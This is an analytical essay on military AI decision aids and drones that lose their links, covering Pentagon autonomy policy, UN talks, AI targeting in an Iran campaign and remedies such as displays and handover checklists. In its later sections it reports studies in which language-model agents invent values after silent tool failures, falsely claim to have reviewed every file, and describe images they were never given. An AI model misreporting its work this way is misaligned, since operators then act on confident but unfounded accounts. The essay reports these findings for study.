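Aborting is usually the safest choice for anybody near the target. The drone may crash in an empty field or circle until contact returns, though a drone with a warhead still has to come down somewhere. A serious military objection is that a jammer becomes a complete defence if every drone aborts when its link fails. Soldiers on the side that launched the attack may also die if the tanks reach them.

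Returning saves the drone, but it needs fuel and a way to navigate, and many loitering munitions are built for a one-way trip. Its own side's air defences may also mistake a drone flying home out of contact for an attacker. The Tornado shot down in 2003 and the jets the Gettysburg fired on in 2024 were crewed friendly aircraft returning without a visible IFF reply.

If drones continue an approved attack after losing the link, jamming doesn't stop the attack and the enemy has less reason to jam. But the enemy can then use jamming to cut off the only person able to call the attack off. In a June 2026 letter to the US defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, so that allied countries would restrict American use of their bases. A lost link would make this easier, because an enemy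 could wait until the drones were out of contact and then send vehicles that resembled the target past an allied post.

The choice between continuing and aborting resembles the one facing an isolated Patriot crew, and the same threshold applies. If destroying a tank would save 10 soldiers and hitting a wrong vehicle would kill 4 people, continuing saves more lives on average as long as the chance that the target is an enemy tank is above 4/14, or about 29%. That chance was above the threshold at 10 minutes (56%) and below it at 20 (24%). Even when continuing would save more lives on average, the law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and a 30% chance that it is an enemy tank would be poor verification.

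It seems better to tie the drone's behaviour to the limits of the approval than to the state of the link. Losing the link doesn't make the approval wrong, but it means nobody can renew it. A drone that loses contact two seconds before impact, with the approved target in view, has lost almost nothing and might as well continue. One that loses contact 20 minutes out could carry on until the approval expires, then abort or return. This works only if somebody has set the limits in advance and the drone breaks off when it can't tell whether it is still within them.

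### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on this is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its first edition (2012) distinguished *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, from *autonomous* weapons, which can select targets themselves once someone has activated them. It required designers to ensure that, if the link degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected.

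This rule allowed a drone to finish an attack on an approved target after losing contact, but not to look for a new one. It didn't define how long a selection remained valid, so it would not have resolved the case of the scattered tanks.

The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the sentence, though other parts of the new text cover some of the same points.

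| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons on drones that lose contact | Must not select and attack new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe that fits the commander's and operator's intentions | A timeframe, an area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to those limits | Terminate, or seek more operator input | Terminate, or obtain more operator input |
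| Supervised autonomous defence exempt from senior review | Defence of manned bases and platforms, against targets other than people | Also networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere, and defence of drones; only against equipment |

Dropping the 2012 sentence probably changed less than it appears to. Under the 2023 edition, a weapon that would start choosing its own targets when its link failed has a mode in which it works as an autonomous weapon, so it needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Under the 2012 edition, weapons that broke its rule also went to senior officials, so neither edition banned such weapons outright. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, was running the responsible Pentagon office in 2023. He called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements",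 according to Breaking Defense. Still, the old sentence required designers to address lost communications specifically, and they can more easily satisfy a general definition without thinking about the problem.

A weapon that can't stay within its limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input." When the link is down, it can't reach an operator, so it must terminate. But the limits come from the commander's intentions, so a commander who intends a two-hour search of a large area can satisfy the rule with very little idea of what the weapon will encounter.

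The 2023 edition is more helpful on the tanks, because it gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group and says that a particular model of tank is *not* one. Once the formation has scattered and the drones can identify tanks only by model and location, they no longer seem to be attacking a group the operator selected. On this reading, a swarm that keeps searching is acting as an autonomous weapon, and officials should have reviewed it as one. The directive doesn't say this directly, and Just Security is right to ask the Pentagon to clarify such cases.

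The 2023 edition also creates a difficulty for air defence. It exempts some *operator-supervised* weapons from senior review, including those that defend a base from another location over a network. It defines operator-supervised weapons as those whose operators can intervene and stop an engagement even when the system fails, and it counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. Under a literal reading, a remote launcher that keeps firing after its link drops is no longer operator-supervised, and it is hard to see how it could keep the exemption.

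### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Both editions require a weapon's design to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left the term vague because the right level depends on the situation.

The phrase does have some content. The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who fights back, trained operators, feedback on the state of the system, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack and, as the War on the Rocks article correctly says, it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Just Security interprets it to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. That may describe what the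 Pentagon had approved, but the directive allows the officials to approve one.

The standard is rather weak at ensuring that an operator could catch an error. It requires that the design *allow* judgment, and judgment 20 minutes before the attack might count. A reviewer could make it much stronger by asking how often operators catch the error in tests where the target changes after contact ends, and how often the weapon breaks off those attacks by itself. The requirement for realistic testing gives officials a basis for requesting these figures.

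### The update that the White House ordered

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The 2012 rule on lost communications had already been removed in 2023, so the update could only restore it, replace it, or leave it out.

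The memorandum can support both stricter and looser treatment of lost links. It calls for military AI to be *robust* (able to keep working under varied and unexpected conditions) and *controllable* (open to human monitoring and corrective action). These goals conflict under jamming, because a drone that carries on without its link is more robust but less controllable, and the memorandum doesn't rank the two. It also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". This worried Gallego, who asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by the recommendations of AI decision aids.

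Campaigners thought the standard was already in danger. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a January memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. The memo doesn't seem to have repealed Directive 3000.09, because in June the White House ordered an update to the directive and Gallego still described it as the Pentagon's core policy. The direction of policy is clearer than its legal effect. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon also decided to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

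Human Rights Watch describes Anthropic's red line as weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Whether a jammed drone fits that description depends on what counts as "involvement". A person was involved in the sense that they chose to launch it and told it what to look for, even if they had no idea what it would hit.

The directive also covers only weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system too. This would matter for prior approval, because software could compile the list of targets before the link failed and a person could approve it without checking. The drone would then attack only targets an operator had selected, as the directive requires of a semi-autonomous weapon, even though no person had judged them.

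### The talks at the UN

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts later took over the work. The group decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. It adopted one on 4 September 2026, despite objections from several sides.

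Such a group can reach consensus without agreeing, because consensus means only that nobody was willing to block the text. Several of the group's long-standing disagreements bear directly on what a weapon may do while out of contact.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces use them. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene and switch them off in time. Under the limits on duration and area, prior approval would expire. But a drone that continues alone for 20 minutes after losing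 its link can't meet the requirement for timely intervention. A strict version of that requirement might allow a weapon to operate without a link only in the last few seconds of an attack.

Human Rights Watch and other members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign also want a treaty. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch urged governments meeting in Geneva to oppose the American decisions. The campaigners reasonably worry that "appropriate" judgment can mean almost anything, since a commander's intention to search a wide area for a long time can meet that standard. A treaty that required human control would have the same problem unless it specified when humans had to exercise it.

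The United States has long preferred non-binding principles and national policies such as Directive 3000.09. Its position on prior approval is closer to the ICRC's than one might expect from the dispute over a treaty, because the directive also requires limits on time and area. They differ mainly over who sets those limits. American policy leaves this to the commander, who knows the battlefield but also wants the attack to succeed.

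Russia argues that existing law is enough and opposes new binding rules. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution that asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for it, and Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, was one of 11 countries that abstained. If the Ukrainian reports about the V2U are accurate, Russia already relies on the practice it is defending. Ukraine has a similar interest in drones that can finish an attack through Russian jamming, so a rule requiring every drone to abort when it loses its link would be unpopular with both countries.

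The experts' work was meant to inform the convention's Review Conference of 16–20 November 2026. Any new protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to definitions, and the example of the scattered tanks suggests why these are so hard to settle. Two governments could both accept that a human must select the target and still disagree about whether a human had selected the last tank under the trees.

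## Do the lessons apply to AI aids built on learned models?

Most of the recorded accidents involve software whose rules were written by engineers. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile because the jet met a list of criteria, and investigators who knew the criteria could tell that they were too broad. Newer aids learn their criteria from examples, so investigators may have no such list to examine.

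The four conditions for catching an error still apply. An operator who has only the aid's own display can't tell that a label is wrong, whether a written rule or a trained model produced it. But learned aids make different errors, and they may need a working link to a distant computer.

### From written criteria to learned ones

The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* combines a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's own comments. The ICRC contrasts rule-based aids, which always give the same output for the same input, with learned aids, which work with probabilities. This contrast is slightly overstated, because a trained image classifier also normally gives the same answer to an identical image. But no two images in the field are identical, and Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing that small changes in the input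 can produce substantially different outputs (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

Learned models also tend to fail in settings unlike their training data. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024), Probasco, Burtell and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If its training images all came from Houston, it wouldn't necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. An enemy can create this problem on purpose, and the ICRC warns that deception can quickly make training data obsolete.

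How much of the accident record carries over depends on the type of aid.

| Type of aid | What carries over | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, which labels objects in pictures | A wrong label makes the recommendation that follows from it look reasonable | Nobody can read the criteria, and errors may cluster in unfamiliar scenes |
| Data-fusion model, which combines several sensors | A false track can spread to everyone who uses the shared picture | The model has learned how far to rely on each sensor, and that may be wrong once a sensor is faulty |
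| Language model, which summarises reports and answers questions | Missing reports may leave no trace on the screen | The model can fill the gap with something invented |

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another, and they recommend avoiding the general term where possible. That is good advice here, because a bad result for a chatbot is weak evidence about a radar classifier.

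However, one product can contain all three types. The ICRC is concerned that a complex aid may merge several analyses into a single output that the user can only accept or reject, when each analysis once involved a person. The Patriot crew in Echo Battery could have pressed a tab to see how fast the supposed missile was flying, but an aid that shows only "hostile, recommend strike" gives the operator no intermediate fact to check.

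### The aid can lose its link too

Patriot's computer sits in the same shelter as its crew, so it keeps working when they lose contact with headquarters. But a large learned model may run in a data centre far from the operator. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none.

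The operator knows when the remote model becomes unreachable and nothing replaces it, but the failure is harder to notice when a smaller model on a local computer takes over and the screen looks the same.

A smaller model can be much worse at some kinds of questions than its overall accuracy suggests. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared two models that answer questions about pictures, one with about 7.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 0.5 billion. On 2,000 ordinary questions, the larger got 55.6% right and the smaller 47.8%. Erol then took pictures in which both models had identified an object correctly and asked whether that object was absent. In one of the two image collections, the smaller model wrongly answered "yes" every time, compared with 14% for the larger. The models also differed in design and numerical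 precision, so size may not be the whole explanation. "Is this area clear of civilians?" is also a question about absence, and an operator used to the larger model would have no reason to expect the smaller one to handle it so badly.

A fallback model can make the aid worse at the same moment as the operator loses evidence. Suppose that the remote model is wrong in 2 recommendations out of 100 and the local one in 10, and that the operator's catch rate falls from 80% to 20% when the links fail. The number of wrong recommendations that get through is the number of errors times the share that the operator misses:

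with good links: 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 per 100

with failed links: 10 × 0.8 = 8 per 100

The aid is five times worse and the operator misses four times as large a share, so 20 times as many errors get through. (These numbers are invented.)

### Old data

A model may also keep working with data that have stopped arriving. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give a simple formula for what this costs. If a fact is *a* minutes old when someone decides, the action follows *g* minutes later, and the fact changes at a constant rate *r* per minute, then

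chance that the fact still holds = exp(−*r* × (*a* + *g*))

If facts go out of date at a constant rate of 5% per minute, a fact that was current when the commander approved an attack has a 37% chance of still holding 20 minutes later. If it was already two minutes old at approval, the chance is 33%. Fresher data at approval therefore help very little when the wait is long, and only news that arrives after approval can help much more. A constant rate is a crude assumption for a battlefield, where many things may change at once.

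Merimi and colleagues tested the effect with invented everyday decisions, such as choosing a restaurant in a district that later loses its power supply. In one set of 75 decisions, 48 needed to change because of later news. Without the news, every model was right 36% of the time. When a simple text-matching program passed on the news items that seemed relevant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 97.3% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 98.7%. The limit in this test was whether the models received the news, and jamming prevents them from receiving it.

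Weaker models had trouble even when they received the news. In a second set, where half of the decisions needed to change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.2% when given all the related items and nothing else. The much smaller Ministral 8B scored 59.4%, barely above the 50% it would have scored by never changing a decision. It abandoned every plan affected by a disruption that would end in time for the plan to go ahead. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, made the same mistake and scored only 70.3%, so model size doesn't reliably predict performance on this task.

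A model with a working link may also fail to ask for new data. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, had people judge whether an assistant should look something up again or rely on what it had found earlier in the conversation. Even with a time stamp on every message, no model reached 65% agreement with these judgments, and guessing would score 50%. Newer models may do better. *ChronoState* (2026) connects this problem to sensing systems, where software must also decide whether an old track is still usable.

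### What a fluent summary can hide

A frozen datalink may leave its last tracks on the display. For a language model, the equivalent is a database that reports success but returns an old or unreadable value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested this, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to look up a value, such as a sensor reading, with a tool that never returned a usable one. The researchers counted the answers that either gave an unsupported value without warning or gave a false reason for not providing one.

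| What the tool returned | Share of misleading answers |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |
| "OK", with the text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The average across all six kinds of failure that the tool didn't announce was about 19%. Every announced failure got an honest report. The same division between known and silent failures misled the watch on the Gettysburg, but here the software was misled first and could pass the error on in a confident sentence.

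The result for announced failures may be too encouraging. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that models sometimes claimed success even after a visible failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old and fairly small model by late 2026, and the even smaller models that Sethi's group tested fabricated more.

Stronger models have a related problem with long collections of reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, all of which were available and short enough for the model to take in. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model did not open all the files, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening one. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 covered all the files in 47 of its 100 runs,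 more often than any other model, and falsely claimed complete coverage in 39.

Communications problems did not cause these gaps, which makes the result more worrying for an operator with a bad link. If only six of the usual ten posts' reports get through, the summary may read as smoothly as it did with all ten. Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files, and models that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as models that opened every file. A summary can therefore omit a report that would have shown the recommendation to be wrong.

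Images can also fail to reach a model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images that they had never supplied. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in tests of such models, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the question was medical, the images Gemini 3 Pro made up were biased towards disease. A targeting aid with a blank video feed might be similarly biased towards threats, though these tests can't show whether it would.

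### Does the model's confidence fall when its inputs do?

In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, the researchers could supply an accurate confidence figure, but a learned model has to produce its own.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, degraded 100 photographs of food in six ways and asked small models to choose the right dish from four options. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, gave an average confidence of 87% to 90% under every condition. Compression, blur, glare and tilting had little effect on accuracy, but severe darkness greatly reduced it.

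Ferdous also looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. The last column below shows how often a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Brightness, with added noise in the darkened images | Right answers | Separation of right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.96 |
| 30% | 92% | 0.92 |
| 15% | 22% | 0.62 |

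On the darkest images, Qwen2-VL-2B was right about as often as chance, but its stated confidence was still 87%. Its internal probabilities seem to be a better warning than its stated confidence in every row except the last, though the first two rows each rest on a single wrong answer. Ferdous also tried a standard mathematical correction for overconfidence, which helped in most conditions but made the error worse on dark images.

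A model can be overconfident even without any degradation. The larger model in Erol's comparison had an internal confidence of about 99.9% on questions where its accuracy was 55.6%. Training a model to report its confidence more accurately may not solve the problem. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers varied the written analysis of a model called Qwen3-VL-8B, and its confidence in what it saw usually stayed almost the same. This happened slightly more often after calibration training.

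Sending a description instead of a picture is a natural way to use less bandwidth on a weak link, much as a crew reads a position over the radio when the datalink is down. The experiments in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) suggest that this makes a model's confidence less reliable. Replacing images with text descriptions raised the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from about 9 percentage points to 25, and most of the gap was overconfidence.

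Photographs of food differ greatly from radar tracks, and both of Ferdous's models were small enough to run on a free online service. Tests with military images exist, but they use fairly mild interference. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses radar images of ten types of military vehicle and notes that researchers usually simulate poor conditions with Gaussian noise, which is random. An enemy with a jammer can instead choose the signal that does the most damage. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists resistance to electronic jamming among the aims for target recognition systems.

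### Can AI piece together a broken picture?

Daniels takes the opposite view, arguing that AI could keep track of targets after a system loses contact with its operator, and that decision aids could help people "piece together a fractured picture". Companies including Leidos and Primer AI supported the Atlantic Council's report, although Daniels alone is responsible for its conclusions.

The best evidence for this view comes from self-driving cars, whose software combines cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a fusion model with an unobstructed camera and 90% of its lidar data blocked detected objects better than a model that used only the blocked lidar. The model in *MambaFusion* (2026), which was trained with missing sensors, kept about 85% of its detection score when the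 cameras failed completely and 67% when the lidar did.

A corrupted sensor can be worse than a missing one. According to *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), faulty inputs can lower leading fusion models' results by 5 to 16 points on a standard score for labelling a scene, and a model that uses a bad sensor may do worse than one with a single good sensor. A design that estimates each sensor's reliability lost only 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for a strong competing design. So learned fusion can be more robust than a fixed rule that always uses every sensor, if its designers have prepared it for the fault.

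The radar and camera system in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) kept tracking objects when either sensor stopped working. But when the radar detected something that wasn't there, the combined picture showed it as a person. This error closely resembles the false track that two Patriot batteries and their headquarters shared in 2003.

These tests measured what the software detected, and nobody had to make decisions from its output, so they missed a side effect of good fusion. If the track continues smoothly after a sensor fails, the operator gets a better picture but doesn't see the break that might have prompted a second look, so filling the gap helps the operator's judgment only if the aid also marks it.

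### Maven and the war in Iran

The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence platform, in its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) describes Maven as analysing data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. In March the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget.

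O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing The Washington Post, is more careful and credits AI "in part" for the first day's pace. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but links this to a Reuters story dated 20 March, before the total in O'Connor's account had reached 13,000. "Supported" is also vague, since it could mean that a model proposed the target or that an officer used Maven's map to follow a mission that people had planned without it.

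A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate alone doesn't show whether people had time to check them. Fifty teams working in parallel would each have had 72 minutes per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how many people checked each target, how long they spent on it, and how many targets they rejected.

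Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. Steven Feldstein, a former official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thought leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory, a criticism that would apply even if every target had been correct.

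The debate also covered a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) connects the strike with the Pentagon's plans, but that connection isn't evidence that an AI system selected the school. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, but other things may have changed at the same time.

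On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time, and said that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that shortening decisions this way makes it hard to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment. Chapa urged lawmakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Oliverio contrasts these questions with asking only how autonomous the system is.

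Chapa came closest of these witnesses to the problem of poor links. The rest of the testimony, like the strike figures, is evidence about speed and volume. Reviewers can be overwhelmed even when every link works, and adding more reviewers would help with that. It would not help a reviewer who has only one target to consider but lacks the report that would have cleared it.

### The missing experiment

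To test this directly, researchers would give trained operators a real learned aid, deliberately degrade the communication links, and count how many wrong recommendations the operators caught. Such experiments are hard to find in the open literature, although armed forces may have run some and kept the results secret.

Existing studies cover only parts of this question. The tests of models with missing or noisy inputs did not involve operators. Walker's swarm experiment had a delayed link, but operators received no recommendations to refuse. McGuirl and Sarter studied experienced pilots using an aid whose reliability changed, but they did not test a failing link. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes teamwork between AI and expert operators in high-risk fields as understudied.

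Research on teams gives mixed results even with good communications. According to the survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), AI improves coordination in structured teams under stable conditions, while all-human teams often do better in tasks with unmanned aircraft. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams performed worse when they believed a teammate was an AI, although a human expert was secretly controlling it. The difference disappeared in easy tasks. This suggests that people's beliefs about AI can affect a team regardless of what the software can do. However, a human expert doesn't make the same mistakes as a learned model.

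Those mistakes could make the operator's job either harder or easier. The earlier calculation, in which 20 times as many errors got through, assumed that the local model's errors were as hard to spot as any others. If they were absurd, like a tank in a lake, operators might catch most of them even with poor links. If they were plausible and came with 87% confidence, the calculation could underestimate how many get through. An experiment could separate these effects by degrading only the aid's inputs for one group, only the operators' other sources for a second, and both for a third.

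## Which designs, procedures and training help?

Without that experiment, the evidence for remedies comes from older decision aids, from other professions, and from accidents that a remedy might have prevented. This evidence is very uneven. The Navy tested new displays on experienced officers in the 1990s, but tests of a rule that suspends firing authority when sensors fail are hard to find. A remedy also has to fit the failure. A better display can't help a crew that has no independent evidence to show on it, and more training doesn't lengthen the time available to decide.

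### Displays that show the evidence

The US Navy set up its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, TADMUS, in response to the Vincennes shootdown. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. The display was meant to fix problems seen in earlier tests, where experienced officers using their normal equipment mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track regardless of what they learned later. The crew of the Vincennes had made at least the last two mistakes.

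The prototype replayed a selected track's height and distance over time, and an arrow showed whether it was climbing or descending. Alerts showed their age, which officers cared about, instead of the time they occurred. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, the assumptions behind it, and any missing information. For instance, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft was armed in order to treat it as a threat, and could send a friendly aircraft to check.

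Eight expert teams tried an early version in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with it and two without, and all the scenarios had many ambiguous tracks and little time. When teams had the early version, they identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when these tracks may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. They exchanged less of the basic sensor data by voice, probably because they could read it themselves.

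This is good evidence that a display can help experts notice what matters sooner. The evidence that it prevents mistaken shootdowns is weaker, because the officers only rated the evidence panel as useful for this. The experiment also couldn't separate the effects of the different panels, and officers spent more time on the quick summaries than on the evidence panel. That fits how they worked, since about 87% of their exchanges when assessing a situation involved matching it to something familiar and only 12% involved constructing a new explanation.

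For a crew with failing sensors, the evidence panel would need to show the source, age and condition of each item. On the Gettysburg, it might have listed "no IFF reply" with a note that known friendly jets were also failing to answer. It might also have marked "all friendly aircraft have landed" as an assumption. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. The experiments with updated reliability displays, especially the one with pilots in icing conditions, suggest that the panel would help if its reliability information was right. The panel would also make the screen more crowded, and it couldn't show a fault that neither the software nor the crew had found.

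### A source that the aid doesn't control

A panel can list five items that all come from one radar. To catch an error in that radar, the operator needs a source that doesn't depend on it, such as a voice circuit to another ship. The captain of the Sides had such a source in 1988, when he checked the supposed F-14 with his own ship's radar and found that it didn't behave like a fighter.

Designers can let the operator see a source directly while the aid also uses it. This costs the aid nothing, but if that source is wrong, the operator and the aid may make the same mistake. Alternatively, designers can withhold the source from the aid. Suppose this raises the aid's error rate from 2% to 3%, but raises the operator's catch rate from 20% to 60%. Then 1.2 errors per 100 recommendations get through instead of 1.6. If the catch rate rises only to 40%, 1.8 get through, and it would have been better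 to give the aid the source. (These numbers are invented.)

Someone also has to check the separate source. The students in Skitka's study had gauges that were always right, but they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to make operators examine a problem themselves is to hide the aid's answer until they have given their own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other designs meant to force people to think, which made them either wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy demanding thought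 benefited more than others.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports less encouraging results from a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in the criterion than an improvement in d′. An air-defence operator who became equally reluctant to agree with an AI might overrule it both when it mistakes a friendly jet for a threat and when it correctly identifies a missile.

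Judging first also takes time, so it is probably better suited to distant tracks, which an operator could classify before the aid's label appears, than to a recommendation to fire within 20 seconds. A written reminder is quicker but may have no effect, as when Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction.

### Reducing automation when its inputs fail

Letting an aid decide less when its inputs are failing can be dangerous, even though it seems sensible. In 2009, ice caused the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 to disagree, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, a flurry of alerts made it very difficult for the pilots to recognise what was happening. They also report concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills.

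It was defensible for the autopilot to switch off, because it had no reliable speed data. But this gave the pilots a much harder job just when they had less information.

Air defence allows a smaller step, from automatic fire to fire only with an operator's consent. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe to Patriot after 2003. The system still tracks and recommends, but an operator has to approve each engagement. The setting replaces the improvised use of launchers on standby and should prevent a repeat of the "ready" order that led to Nathan White's death. It won't help an operator who believes a wrong label. Patriot was already in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues, and a person confirmed the engagement.

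Aegis crews have more choice about what to turn off, because they can separately activate automatic IFF queries, automatic labelling, the removal of false tracks and automatic fire. A crew with faulty IFF could therefore stop the automatic labelling that depends on it and keep the other automatic functions. The crew would then have to do some work manually, so it needs to practise.

Annett and Giordano propose adjusting automation to the situation, with more human involvement when the risk is high, more autonomy when time is short, and mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds. An unknown aircraft approaching a ship at night is both high-risk and urgent, so a commander would still have to decide which condition takes priority. The proposal is a reasonable starting point, but they report no test of it.

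### Handovers, firing authority and cease-fire calls

Sometimes people know about a fault that the software has missed but don't tell the next watch, as happened with the Gettysburg's IFF. A fixed handover list covering every sensor and link would clearly help.

The best evidence for structured handovers comes from hospitals. Amy Starmer and colleagues, in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), studied nine hospitals where junior doctors learned to hand over patients in a standard way. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while spoken handovers took about as long as before. Other changes at the hospitals may have contributed, and conditions on a warship are very different. Still, a handover checklist takes so little effort that a navy shouldn't need much more evidence to adopt one.

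An entry on the list such as "six of ten known friendly jets didn't show a reply last night" is more useful than "IFF intermittent", because an operator can use it to judge how suspicious to be of an aircraft that doesn't reply. A unit can also avoid changing the watch while its own aircraft are landing, though a tired crew then has to stay on longer.

A rule on firing authority would set in advance how much evidence a crew can lose before it needs confirmation to fire, so that a frightened crew doesn't have to decide. The rule should vary with the kind of target, as with the isolated Patriot crews, and with which source has failed. If IFF is faulty, for example, a ship might need confirmation from the carrier before firing at anything that could be a returning jet, but keep its authority to fire at anything too fast to be one.

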